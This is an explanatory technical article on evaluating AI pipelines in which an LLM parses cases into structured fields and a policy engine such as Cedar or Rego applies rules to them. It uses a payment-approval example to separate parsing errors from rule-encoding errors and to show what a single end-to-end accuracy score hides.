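# Separating parsing errors from policy-check errors when evaluating multi-stage AI pipelines

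## Systems that read a case and then check it against a policy

Many AI systems that apply an organisation's rules work in two steps. The **parsing stage**, or extraction, turns a raw case (a document, a message or an action a software agent proposes) into structured fields. The **policy check** then applies rules to those fields and returns a decision, such as allow, deny or escalate to a person. Either step can cause a wrong decision, because the fields may misstate the case or the rules may be wrong or wrongly applied. Staged evaluation measures the two steps separately so that maintainers know which one to fix.

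### One payment request, from e-mail to decision

For example, a company's staff might request payments by e-mail, under a finance policy whose only rule is that a payment over $10,000 needs a second approver. One e-mail reads, "Please pay Northgate Printing $12,400 for the spring catalogue. Joan Moreau has approved it."

The parsing stage is typically a large language model (LLM) with instructions to fill in three fields. It turns this message into a **case record**, the set of structured fields that it passes to the policy check: amount, 12,400; recipient, Northgate Printing; approvers, Joan Moreau. The policy check then compares the record with the rule. The amount is greater than 10,000, so the rule applies. The record lists one approver and the rule requires two, so the request violates the policy and the system denies it. The system would have allowed the payment if the record had listed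 a second approver or an amount of 9,800.

Real finance offices have rules of this kind. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Internal Controls for Cash Disbursements* recommends two authorised signatures or approvals for payments above a set threshold, to strengthen oversight of large transactions. Under Loyola University Chicago's *Approving Requests in Excess of $5000* (2012), a requisition over $5,000 that lacks two authorised approvals goes back to the department that sent it.

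In the payment system, the policy check does not receive the e-mail. This is normal for a policy engine, the software component that evaluates rules. For example, a program that needs a decision from Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, sends it structured data. This keeps the rules separate from ordinary language, but if the parsing stage records the wrong amount, the policy check cannot check it against the e-mail.

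The design is also common outside payments. In access control, a decision point compares a request's attributes (who is asking, for which resource, from where) with the policy and returns permit or deny (*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, 2025). In contract review, *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) uses an LLM to answer factual questions about clauses and a separate evaluator to apply the company's rules to the answers. For AI agents that use software tools, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gateway. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway intercepts each tool call and evaluates it against stored policies before the tool runs.

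The agent case most resembles the payment system. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes a refund in which an agent calls a refund tool with the amount 450. The gateway puts that amount and the user's identity in a structured request, and a rule that permits refunds under 500 allows the call. The agent did the parsing when it turned whatever the customer wrote into the number 450.

### Reading the policy and reading the case

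Before the payment system can check anything, somebody has to turn the sentence "a payment over 10,000 needs a second approver" into a rule that a computer can run. This step, reading the policy, happens once for each version of the policy. Reading the case, which converts a raw request into a case record, happens for every request.

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) strictly separates reading a case from checking it against the policy. In a one-time step, an LLM translates the policy document into a logic program and a schema, which lists the facts the program needs about a case. For each new query, an LLM fills in the schema without seeing the full policy text, and a solver (a program that derives what follows from a set of logical statements) works out the decision.

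Separating parsing from the policy check can greatly improve accuracy. On 300 questions about airline baggage fees, Nair and colleagues measured an accuracy of 1.00 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with the separation, against 0.38 when the same model received the policy in its prompt and answered directly. The separation also reduced the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) from 11,700 per question to about 1,200. On a workplace-conduct policy, the accuracy advantage disappeared, and all four models they tested scored between 0.93 and 0.97 with or without the separation. Conduct rules depend on judgments about what happened rather than on weights and counts, so the parsing stage has to make those judgments and little is left for the solver to do. If the payment policy required a second approver for "unusual" payments, the case record would need a field for whether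 a payment is unusual, and most of the decision would depend on how the parsing stage filled it in.

People can read the policy themselves, but *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes that work as slow and error-prone. LLMs increasingly do it instead, including for access-control rules, as in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026). A single system may therefore use an LLM to read both the policy and the case. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at a Chinese state-owned tourism company. It converts pricing documents into trees of conditions ahead of time, then reads each travel order as it comes in. In 97% of cases, the order is a screenshot of a chat message.

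Misreading an e-mail causes an error in one case record, though the same error may recur with similar e-mails, but misreading the policy causes an error in the rule, which affects every request the rule covers until someone corrects it.

### Parsing errors and governance errors

The term "extraction error" is ambiguous because reading a case and reading a policy both involve extracting something from text. Two narrower terms avoid this ambiguity. A **parsing error** occurs when the case record leaves something out or differs from what the raw case states. A **governance error** occurs when the policy check makes a wrong decision on a correct case record, whether because someone encoded the rule badly or because the system misapplied a good rule. A mistake in reading the policy is therefore a governance error.

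In the Northgate request, a parsing error occurs if the parsing stage records the amount as 1,240 dollars instead of 12,400. The policy check then correctly finds that 1,240 is below the threshold and allows the payment. If the case record holds the right amount but the threshold is wrongly encoded as 100,000, the system also allows the payment, but because of a governance error. In both cases, the company sees 12,400 dollars leave the account with one approval.

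AWS makes the same distinction for its Automated Reasoning checks, which test chatbot answers against a company's written rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, LLMs first translate a conversation into variables, and a solver then checks the variables against the rules. When a test gives an unexpected result, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* tells developers to look at the variables first. If an employee wrote "2 years" and the variable for months of service holds 2 instead of 24, the translation is wrong. If the variables are right, the problem is in the rules. One possible cause is a rule that the software "misextracted" from the source document, such as a requirement of 24 months of service when the document says 12.

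Encoding mistakes can be much smaller than that. Loyola requires two approvals for amounts "in excess of" $5,000, while Grambling State University (2002) requires them at "$5,000 or greater". The policies differ only for a payment of exactly $5,000, so a programmer who confuses "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" gets only that payment wrong. A sample rule from AWS permits transfers "when the amount is less than $10,000". If a programmer copied this rule into the payment system as the test for whether one approver is enough, the system would deny a payment of exactly $10,000 that the company's policy allows.

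A governance error can also occur outside the encoding. *TRACE* (2026), which traces the failures of AI agents to the step that caused them, gives the example of an agent that has to validate a consultant's invoice for $45,000. The agent registers the amount and the vendor correctly, and the analysis places the root cause one step later, where the agent looks up the company's payment procedure. The boundary between parsing and governance errors also differs from the boundary between LLMs and ordinary code. In the tourism system, an LLM picks the branch of the pricing tree that fits the order. If it picks the wrong branch for a correctly read order, it has made a governance error.

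### Counting right and wrong decisions

Evaluators measure how often a system is wrong by comparing its decisions with the ones the policy requires when read correctly. The "positive" class is usually whatever the system is looking for. A policy check looks for violations, so a positive case is a request that actually breaks the rule, whether or not the system detects it.

Suppose the payment system handles 1,000 requests, of which 100 are violations. The prevalence, or share of positive cases, is therefore 10%. The system denies 125 requests, and 80 of those are violations. Four counts describe the outcome, and the table that holds them is called a confusion matrix. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains it using a spam filter as an example.

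| | Request violates the policy | Request complies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System denies | 80 true positives (TP) | 45 false positives (FP) | 125 |
| System allows | 20 false negatives (FN) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a missed violation, such as a large payment that goes out without its second approval. A false positive is a false alarm that, for example, stops a legitimate payment. Five standard metrics summarize the four counts.

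| Metric | What it measures | Formula | In this batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 935 / 1,000 = 0.935 |
| Precision | Share of denials that are real violations | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 125 = 0.64 |
| Recall | Share of violations that the system denies | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 225 ≈ 0.71 |
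| False-positive rate | Share of compliant requests that the system denies | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 0.05 |

Accuracy looks best of the five but is the least informative. A system that allowed everything would be right about the 900 compliant requests and score 0.90 without catching any violations. Its precision would be undefined, because it denies nothing and the denominator is zero. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives the same accuracy, 0.90, for a classifier that flags nothing and for one whose precision and recall are both 0.50. In the payment batch, too, a system that caught 50 of the 100 violations and raised 50 false alarms would make 100 mistakes, as many as the system that allowed everything.

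Precision and the false-positive rate both reflect false alarms, but precision is measured over all denials and the false-positive rate over all compliant requests. The payment system denies only 5% of compliant requests, but because these outnumber violations nine to one, the 45 false alarms make up 36% of all denials.

F1 leaves out true negatives, so a large number of easy, compliant requests cannot inflate it. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it also stays close to the lower of the two. A system that denied all 1,000 requests would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10; their ordinary average is 0.55, but their F1 is only 0.18. When choosing which metric should carry the most weight, Google advises recall if missed positives do more harm and the false-positive rate if false alarms do. A finance office worried about fraud would look at recall first, though suppliers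 waiting for payment would probably prefer that it look at the false-positive rate.

### Repairs differ by stage

The payment system made 65 wrong decisions in the batch, missing 20 violations and raising 45 false alarms. The right fix depends on which stage caused the errors. Suppose the system missed the 20 violations because the parsing stage mistook colleagues copied on the e-mail for approvers. The remedy is a clearer description of the approvers field or a better model. If a finance director lowered the threshold to 5,000 instead, the rule would apply to many more payments, and the system would still count the copied colleagues as approvers. Now suppose the system missed them because the threshold was wrongly encoded as 100,000. Replacing the language model would then recover none of the missed violations.

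In Nair and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the baggage questions rose from 0.61 with the smallest of their four models to 1.00 with GPT-OSS-120B, so using a model that read the cases better was worthwhile. On income tax, all four models scored 0.31. They all used the same encoding of the tax rules, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their encodings have gaps. Identical scores from such different models suggest that the encoding limited accuracy, though the same pattern could appear if something in the cases was equally hard for every model.

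Different people also fix the two kinds of error. In the tourism system, operators correct the extracted details of an order on one screen before pricing begins, and nearly half of all orders need changes to their list of items. Tourism managers can review and edit the pricing trees on a separate screen without knowing how to program, and a tree goes into use only after it passes automatic checks. Editing a tree changes the price for every later customer it covers, whereas correcting a travel date affects only one quotation. AWS likewise advises its customers to check the translation before changing the rules, because improving the variable descriptions is quicker and less risky.

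Nobody can assign a repair this way if the system does everything at once. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned factory shift logs into structured summaries with a single prompt. Every output was well-formed, but none contained all the required sections, and the engineers could not trace a wrong field to a particular decision. When they split the work into separate passes, the share of complete summaries rose to 47%. The split also let them see that every remaining failure came from a shift in which the operator had logged no system conditions. Fixes for those shifts raised the share to 100% on a test set of 15 synthetic logs.

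## How a parsing error becomes a wrong policy decision

A parsing error leads to a wrong decision only if the policy check returns a different answer for the wrong case record than for the right one. Suppose payments over $10,000 need a second approver, and an e-mail asks for $12,000 that only one person has approved. If the parsing stage reads the amount as $1,200, the system wrongly allows the payment, as in the Northgate example. If it reads the amount as $15,000, the system still denies the request because the amount is still over the threshold.

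### From the misread e-mail to the decision

A parsing stage can record a wrong value, leave a field out, reverse a meaning, invent a field or miss a case. The table traces examples of each error through to the policy decision.

| Parsing error | What the e-mail contains | What the case record contains | Right decision | Actual decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong value | $12,000, one approver | 1,200, one approver | Deny | Allow |
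| Wrong value | $12,000, one approver | 15,000, one approver | Deny | Deny |
| Wrong value | $1,200, one approver | 12,000, one approver | Allow | Deny |
| Missing field | $12,000, one approver | No amount, one approver | Deny | Depends on the wording of the rule |
| Reversed meaning | $12,000, one approval, one refusal | 12,000, two approvers | Deny | Allow |
| Invented field | $12,000, one approver | 12,000, two approvers, one of them fictitious | Deny | Allow |
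| Missed case | Two requests, the second for $12,000 with one approver | The first request only | Deny the second request | None on the second request |

The size of a parsing error does not reliably predict its effect on the decision. With one approver, misreading $9,990 as $10,010 turns an approval into a refusal, while misreading $12,000 as $1.2 million leaves the refusal unchanged. With two approvers, misreading the amount cannot change the decision. Two errors can also cancel out. If an e-mail asks for $9,000 with one approver, and the parsing stage reads $90,000 and mistakes a copied colleague for a second approver, the system still correctly allows the payment.

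An error that is harmless under one rule may matter under another. If the company raised its threshold to $14,000, the $12,000 request would comply, but a recorded amount of $15,000 would still lead to a refusal. The error would also matter if the payment software took the amount from the case record, because the supplier would receive $3,000 too much once a second person approved the request.

A parsing stage usually reverses a meaning by missing a "not" or its equivalent. An e-mail might read, "Joan Moreau has approved it, but Sam Okafor has declined to." If the parsing stage lists both people as approvers, it has turned Okafor's refusal into an approval. Yes-or-no fields are especially vulnerable because any misreading reverses their value, whereas a misread amount may still fall on the correct side of the threshold.

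Invented fields are a known problem in systems that pair a language model with a solver. *CPUNeSy* (2026), which describes a method for checking what a model adds to a reasoning problem, lists facts unsupported by the source as a common failure. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports counts for a related error. Its verifier checks whether a model's answer obeys the user's instructions and relies on GPT-4.1 to hand the answer to the checking code. The verifier wrongly passed 23 answers, and in all 23 GPT-4.1 had altered the answer instead of copying it. Only one of the 18 answers that the verifier wrongly failed had this cause. A possible explanation is that models tend to correct text as they copy it, which removes the violations the checker is meant to detect. A parsing stage that did the same would add a second approver to a request that lacked the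 required one.

When the parsing stage misses a case, the policy check never runs on it. If the finance office pays only what the system has allowed, the supplier waits for its money. But if a clerk sees that the system has allowed "the e-mail" and pays both requests in it, the $12,000 goes out without a second approval.

The same gap can occur within a single document. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) describes a training method in which an LLM converts another model's output into structured elements, such as factual claims and citations, and fixed rules then check them. One rule requires a citation for every factual claim. If the LLM fails to extract an uncited claim, the rule is never applied to it and the claim passes.

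### What policy engines do with a missing field

The effect of a missing field depends on the policy engine and on how the programmer wrote the rule. The gateway for AI agents in the refund example uses Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), companies can write rules in ordinary language and have software convert them to Cedar, a step that can introduce its own governance errors.

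A Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. For each request, every rule evaluates to true, false or error, and a rule that needs an absent field produces an error. Cedar ignores rules that produce an error when it decides the request. If any forbid rule is true, it denies the request. Otherwise, it allows the request if any permit rule is true and denies it if none is.

A programmer could write the payment rule in two ways, provided that the case record includes the number of approvers. The forbid version permits all payments and then forbids those that violate the policy:

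```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 10000 && context.approver_count < 2 };
```

The permit version permits only the payments that comply:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount <= 10000 || context.approver_count >= 2 };
```

The two versions always give the same answer on a complete record, but they give opposite answers if the amount is missing. In the forbid version, the forbid rule produces an error and Cedar skips it. The general permit rule is still true, so Cedar allows the payment. In the permit version, Cedar skips the only permit rule and denies the payment because nothing else permits it.

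The permit version is safer but also makes mistakes. A payment with two approvers complies whatever its amount, yet the permit version denies it if the amount is missing, because Cedar checks the amount first and stops at the error. If the programmer puts the approver test first, Cedar finds it true and allows the payment without checking the amount. The decision on an incomplete record therefore depends on the order of the two conditions, even though the order makes no logical difference.

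Cedar's designers chose to skip faulty rules. They considered denying every request for which any rule produced an error, but an application with 100 working rules might then refuse everything because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar lists the errors in the diagnostics that accompany each decision, so an application can check them and overrule an approval.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) illustrates the risk with a rule that forbids connections to an administrator's endpoint unless they come through the administrators' network. When a connection came from elsewhere, the calling software left out the network field instead of setting it to false. The rule therefore failed on the connections it was meant to stop, and Cedar allowed them. The suggested remedies include always filling in the field and making the rule check whether the field exists.

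Cedar's validator compares rules with a schema and warns about optional fields that a rule reads without first checking that they exist. A programmer might respond by adding `context has amount &&` to the start of the forbid version's condition. If the amount were missing, the condition would then be false, so Cedar would still allow the payment, but the error would no longer appear in the diagnostics. To refuse the payment, the rule has to forbid requests that have no amount, for example by starting the condition with `!(context has amount) ||`.

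The software around the engine can also change the outcome. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a component that checks an AI agent's tool calls with Cedar and denies any call that causes an evaluation error. This component would refuse a call with a missing amount even under the forbid version. The protection fails if other software replaces the missing value with a placeholder, because a placeholder causes no error. For a tool that deploys software, Strands Agents therefore recommends listing the permitted environments instead of forbidding "production", because a rule against "production" would allow calls whose environment is missing or spelled differently, such as "Production" or "prod".

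Open Policy Agent's language, Rego, treats an absent field as "undefined" instead of raising an error. As *Policy Language* explains, any expression that refers to an undefined value is also undefined, even a test that two things are unequal. The payment rule can be written in the same two ways in Rego. If the rule allows payments that meet its conditions, a missing amount leaves `allow` undefined. Programmers usually add `default allow := false`, which, according to Styra's *Rego Keyword*, ensures that the answer is always true or false. If the rule instead defines a violation and allows everything else, a missing amount leaves `violation` undefined, so Rego treats `not violation` as true and the payment goes through.

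The default line makes the system refuse incomplete requests, but those refusals look the same as refusals of real violations. An evaluator who sees only `false` cannot tell whether the amount was too high or missing.

Rego has some less obvious traps. A denial rule often builds a message for the user, and if it uses the function `sprintf` to do so, one undefined value in the message stops the whole rule. For example, if a payment rule's message names the recipient and the recipient field is missing, the rule fails to deny a $12,000 request with one approver, although the policy does not depend on the recipient. Rego's newer string templates print "<undefined>" in place of the missing value, and the rule still works. The keyword `every` is another trap because it is true for an empty list. A rule that every payment in an e-mail must have two approvers therefore passes an e-mail in which the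 parsing stage found no payments.

All of this assumes that the parsing stage leaves the amount field out of the record when it cannot find the amount. If it writes 0 instead, every version of the rule allows the payment, and neither engine reports anything unusual.

### Designs that report reading problems

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks test chatbot answers against a company's rules. *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* defines seven possible results. Four concern the logic, two concern the translation of the text into variables, and one concerns processing limits. The examples below apply these results to statements about the payment policy.

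| Result | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | The claim follows from the stated facts and the rules | "This $12,000 payment complies because two people approved it" |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | "This $12,000 payment complies with one approver" |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts that the text leaves out | "This $12,000 payment complies" |
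| Impossible | The stated facts or the rules contradict each other | A payment with "only one approver" and "two approvers" |
| Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagree about the meaning | "Approved: Joan Moreau, finance director", which could mean one person or two |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | "What's the weather like today?" |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the processing limits | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |

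These checks handle a missing fact differently from Cedar and Rego. If the text gives no amount, the solver leaves it open and may return "satisfiable", with one scenario that makes the claim true and another that makes it false. AWS advises developers to compare the scenarios to find the missing condition, then ask the user about it or add a caveat to the answer.

To detect ambiguity, several LLMs translate the text independently. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing, and the developer sets the minimum score required for a verdict. If four of five models translate the amount in a payment request as 12,000 and one translates it as 1,200, the majority translation has a confidence of 0.8. The solver would give a verdict on it with a minimum of 0.5, but not with a minimum of 0.9. A higher minimum prevents some wrong verdicts but leaves more texts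 without a verdict.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks return findings but do not block anything, so the application still has to act on the results. A "valid" result also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The checks may return "valid" for this claim if no variable records whether a note is fake. The payment system would have the same problem with "Joan Moreau approved it before she left the company in March" if the record had no field for whether an approver still works there. The checks do list the parts of a text that they recognised as relevant but could not translate, and AWS recommends treating these as a warning.

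Some financial decision systems use a fixed threshold to stop incomplete cases. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, a 2026 paper by de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González at the bank Santander, tests such thresholds around an LLM that decides banking cases. Each case has a completeness score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.15, the system defers the case before the LLM runs. If it is below 0.3, the system replaces the LLM's decision with a deferral, or with an escalation when the case's risk score is over 0.7. The deferral message gives the score, the threshold and what would resolve the case, so a reviewer knows that the problem is missing information.

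In one test, researchers reduced completeness to 0.10 in a fifth of the cases and counted how many of those newly ended in a deferral or an escalation. With the thresholds and other fixed checks, 55% did, compared with 35% when the LLM applied the written policy without them. The remaining 45% are not all failures, because they include cases that the system was already deferring or escalating.

Deferring cases can lower measured accuracy. In another test, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González multiplied every completeness score by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 and removed one or two regulatory flags, such as the one for money laundering. The accuracy of the system with fixed checks fell from 0.909 to 0.388, probably in large part because of deferrals. The average score had been 0.52, so the typical case dropped to about 0.26, below the threshold of 0.3. The test kept the correct answers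 from before the information was removed, so deferring a case that was originally clear counted as a mistake.

This design is weak when flags are removed, because the system records a missing flag as 0, the same value it uses when a flag does not apply. One fixed check declines any case that has a money-laundering flag and a risk score over 0.7. Without the flag, that check cannot decline the case, and only the completeness score could reveal the problem. A case that started at 0.60 and fell to 0.36 would pass both thresholds.

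The cases were also synthetic, and each came with a completeness score. A real system has to estimate that score, and a parsing stage that misses the second page of an invoice may well miss it again when scoring the record's completeness. The threshold also needs care. If the payment system measured completeness as the share of its three fields that have a value, a record without an amount would score 0.67 and pass easily. Simply requiring an amount would work better.

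### Confident misreadings

None of these safeguards detects a record that is complete and well-formed but wrong. If the parsing stage reads $12,000 as 1,200 and gets the other fields right, Cedar reports no error, nothing is undefined in Rego, and the record's completeness is 1.0. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that an LLM can hallucinate harmful actions "with complete confidence" and recommends treating the LLM as untrusted.

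For agents, a gateway limits some of the damage because it checks the same amount that the tool will use. An agent that misreads a refund request may pay the customer the wrong sum, but it cannot issue a $600 refund if the rule permits only refunds under $500. The payment system lacks this protection if the finance office pays from the e-mail. The policy check would then approve the parsed amount of 1,200, and the office would pay the $12,000 stated in the e-mail.

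Better formatting does not solve the problem either. Ball cites OpenAI figures in which a 2023 model followed complex output formats less than 40% of the time, while a 2024 model with a feature that enforces the format did so 100% of the time. Such a feature guarantees only that the amount field contains a number, so it would accept 1,200 even if that were the wrong amount. If the format requires an amount and the e-mail has none, the feature may even cause the model to invent one.

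Ball reports an extraction error of 3.2% for the best models and 1.4% when several models extract together, but does not define an extraction error, describe the sample or identify who judged the extractions. If 3.2% is the share of records with an error, about 32 of the payment system's 1,000 requests would have a wrong record. If it is the share of fields with an error, and the errors are independent, about 93 would, because each record has three fields. Ball also gives the extraction fidelity as 96% in one place and 94% in another, which would imply errors of 4% and 6% if fidelity is the share of correct extractions. The rates are therefore rough indications. They also come from reading model outputs, which may be easier or harder to read than a company's e-mails.

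Ball found that a one-point drop in the percentage of extraction errors was associated with a drop of about 0.8 points in the trained models' policy violations, with a correlation of 0.94. This supports the view that extraction limits the method. It does not measure the probability that a misread record leads to a wrong decision, because the violations come from models trained on the checked outputs.

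Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three models each misread 3.2% of records independently and the majority reading was used, at most about 0.3% of records would end up wrong. Ball's 1.4% is more than four times that. Ball does not say how many models were used or how their readings were combined, and some may have been weaker than the best one, but we would expect a gap like this if models often misread the same things. For example, a German supplier's invoice for "12.400" dollars, meaning $12,400, could lead every model to record 12.40. The confidence score would then be 1.0, and the solver would correctly determine that a payment of $12.40 needs only one approver.

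Repeating the extraction with the same model tells us even less. Ball's extractor gave consistent results 99.6% of the time over five runs at its most predictable setting, but a model can also misread an invoice the same way five times.

Cross-checking can still make wrong approvals rare. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, tested redundant translations at Amazon and measured a soundness of over 99%, meaning the system almost never declared an invalid statement valid. Soundness does not count the valid statements that a system fails to confirm, so a system that confirms few statements can score highly while leaving much of the work to people.

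*FOL-Proof* (2026) instead checks the translation against the original sentence. It derives the possible meanings of an English sentence by linguistic analysis and tests whether the model's logical translation is equivalent to one of them. It returns "certified" if it finds a match and "not derivable" if a full search finds none. It has separate verdicts for an inconclusive check and for a translation that breaks the rules of the logical language. This method could catch a misreading that every model shares, because it does not depend on agreement between models. However, certification guarantees that the translation is a possible meaning of the sentence only if the analysis derives no meanings the sentence cannot have. A translation of an ambiguous sentence can also be certified for a meaning the writer did not intend, so "Approved: Joan Moreau, finance director" could still count as two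 approvals.

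## What a single end-to-end score hides

An **end-to-end score** compares a system's final decisions with the correct ones, without checking the case records produced in between. It counts a success even when the system misread the case but still reached the right decision. When a decision is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the cause was a misreading or a badly encoded rule.

Let A be the end-to-end accuracy, the share of all requests that the system decides correctly. It depends on three quantities:

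- a is the share of requests that the parsing stage turns into a correct case record.
- b is the share of correct records on which the policy check makes the right decision.
- c is the share of wrong records on which the system still reaches the decision that the original request calls for.

Every request has either a correct record or a wrong one. Correct records with right decisions make up a·b of all requests, and wrong records with right decisions make up (1 − a)·c. Together they give the accuracy:

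A = a·b + (1 − a)·c

The last term is often above zero because some misreadings leave the decision unchanged. The value of c depends both on which mistakes the parsing stage makes and on how those mistakes affect the rule's output.

Infinitely many combinations of a, b and c give the same value of A. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves more generally that, when each stage of a pipeline has a single quality value, no single continuous score can recover the values of two or more stages, and a pipeline with k stages needs at least k independent metrics. The payment system needs three because c is a third unknown. Evaluators who measure A, a and b can calculate c as (A − a·b) / (1 − a) if some records are wrong.

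### Two pipelines that score 92%

Suppose two versions of the payment system each handle 1,000 requests and decide 920 of them correctly.

| | Pipeline with parsing errors | Pipeline with governance errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct records (a) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Right decisions on correct records (b) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Right decisions on wrong records (c) | 0.20 | No wrong records |
| End-to-end accuracy (A) | 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92 | 0.92 |
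| A if every record were correct | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A if b were 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Both pipelines make 80 mistakes. A perfect parser would remove all 80 from the pipeline with parsing errors but none from the other, which needs a better policy check.

If b and c stay the same, raising a by one percentage point raises A by b − c points, because each repaired record now has a chance b of a right decision instead of c. In the pipeline with parsing errors, that gain is 0.8 points.

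A better parser therefore does little to raise the end-to-end score when the policy check is poor. In the income-tax tests by Nair and colleagues, all four models scored 0.31 overall. In the hardest group of questions, on which every model scored 0.07, the smallest model misread gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final result by $1,956. Such errors did not pull its score below those of the larger models, probably because the incomplete tax rules produced wrong answers on many of the same cases.

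Early mistakes can also lower the scores of later stages. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) tests AI systems that carry out research projects, from the literature review to the finished paper. When its evaluators ran the stages separately, so that no stage built on the system's own earlier errors, three systems scored 12.2, 16.7 and 21.3 points higher overall.

### What the parsing score adds

Suppose a system's accuracy is 0.92, and evaluators check its records and find that a is 0.90. Rearranging the formula gives b = (0.92 − 0.10c) / 0.90. If c is 1, b is 0.82 / 0.90, or about 0.91. If c is 0.20, b is 1. A lower c is impossible because it would make b greater than 1, so b lies between about 0.91 and 1.

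Although that range looks narrow, the company cannot tell from it whether to work on the parser or the rules. If b is 1, all 80 mistakes occurred on wrong records. If b is 0.91, all 80 occurred on correct records, and the 100 misread requests caused no mistakes.

The parsing score is more useful when there are fewer wrong records than wrong decisions. If a were 0.97, only 30 records would be wrong, so at least 50 of the 80 mistakes would be governance errors and b would lie between about 0.92 and 0.95. In general, b lies between (A + a − 1) / a and A / a, and is never below 0 or above 1.

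Even all three values are not enough to identify the cause of each mistake, because a check that made a wrong decision on a misread record might also have made one on the correct record. A substitution test can settle this by rerunning the check on the reference record.

### Errors that cancel

A misread record and a faulty rule can combine to give the right decision. Suppose the parsing stage drops the decimal point from every amount and records $12,400.00 as 1,240,000. A programmer notices that the system refuses too many payments and raises the threshold in the code from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The system now decides every request correctly even though every recorded amount is wrong, so a is 0, c is 1 and A is 1.00.

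If someone then repairs the parser, ordinary payments no longer come near the threshold and the system allows all of them. In a batch with 10% violations, accuracy falls to 0.90. Here b is 0.90 and c is 1, so b − c is negative, which means that improving the parser lowers the system's accuracy.

Real systems show the same effect. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that captions images by detecting objects, composing sentences from the detected words and choosing the best sentence. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the caption became worse, because the language component rated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. Developers may also tune later components to suppress earlier mistakes, and those adjustments can make the output worse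 once the mistakes are fixed.

Retraining the later components does not always help, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* with a system that detects cars and pedestrians. One cause they identify is that the two stages are scored on different things. In the payment system, for example, a new parser might read 50 more recipients correctly and 20 more lists of approvers wrongly. Its field accuracy would rise, but the system's decisions could get worse, because the rule uses the approvers and ignores the recipient.

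A backup can also hide a weak parser. *RaV-IDP* (Jha, 2026) describes a document-processing system that compares each extraction with the original page and sends doubtful ones to GPT-4.1 for another attempt. On questions about documents, the full system scored 0.42 on a text-similarity scale from 0 to 1. A version that discarded doubtful extractions instead of retrying them scored 0.14. A user who saw only the 0.42 would not know how much the score depended on the backup.

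### Accuracy when violations are rare

The two pipelines above score only two points higher than a system that allows everything, which scores 90% on the payment batch. The margin shrinks as violations become rarer. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the accuracy of always choosing the common answer as 1 minus the prevalence, which is 99% if one case in 100 is positive.

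Two systems with an accuracy of 0.92 can also make very different mistakes. If all 80 errors are missed violations, the system catches only 20 of the 100 violations, for a recall of 0.20. If all 80 are false alarms, it catches every violation, for a recall of 1.00, but only 100 of its 180 flags are correct, for a precision of about 0.56.

Rare violations inflate c as well. Suppose the parsing stage records an amount of 0 for 100 requests, of which 10 are violations, and the check allows all 100. Then c is 0.90, although the system has corrected none of the parsing errors. If it reads and decides the other 900 requests correctly, A is 0.99. Evaluators can avoid this inflation by applying the formula to violations alone, where it gives recall instead of accuracy. If 90 of the other 900 requests are violations, c is 0 for violations and recall is 0.90.

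### Why c has to be measured

If a later stage uses a language model, it might notice a wrong record and repair it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tested how well such repairs work, using five models on four benchmarks of mathematics and science questions. In one procedure, three copies of a model debated their answers over five rounds. In the other, a single model reviewed its own answer once. They counted every changed answer as a detection and checked whether the new answer was right.

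The models changed roughly 1% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, benchmark and procedure. In all 14 combinations with enough data, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong, so noticing a problem did not guarantee solving it.

These shares cover only changed answers, so they are not values of 1 − c. If a stage changed 20% of its wrong inputs, got 40% of those changes right, and every unchanged input led to a wrong result, c would be 0.08.

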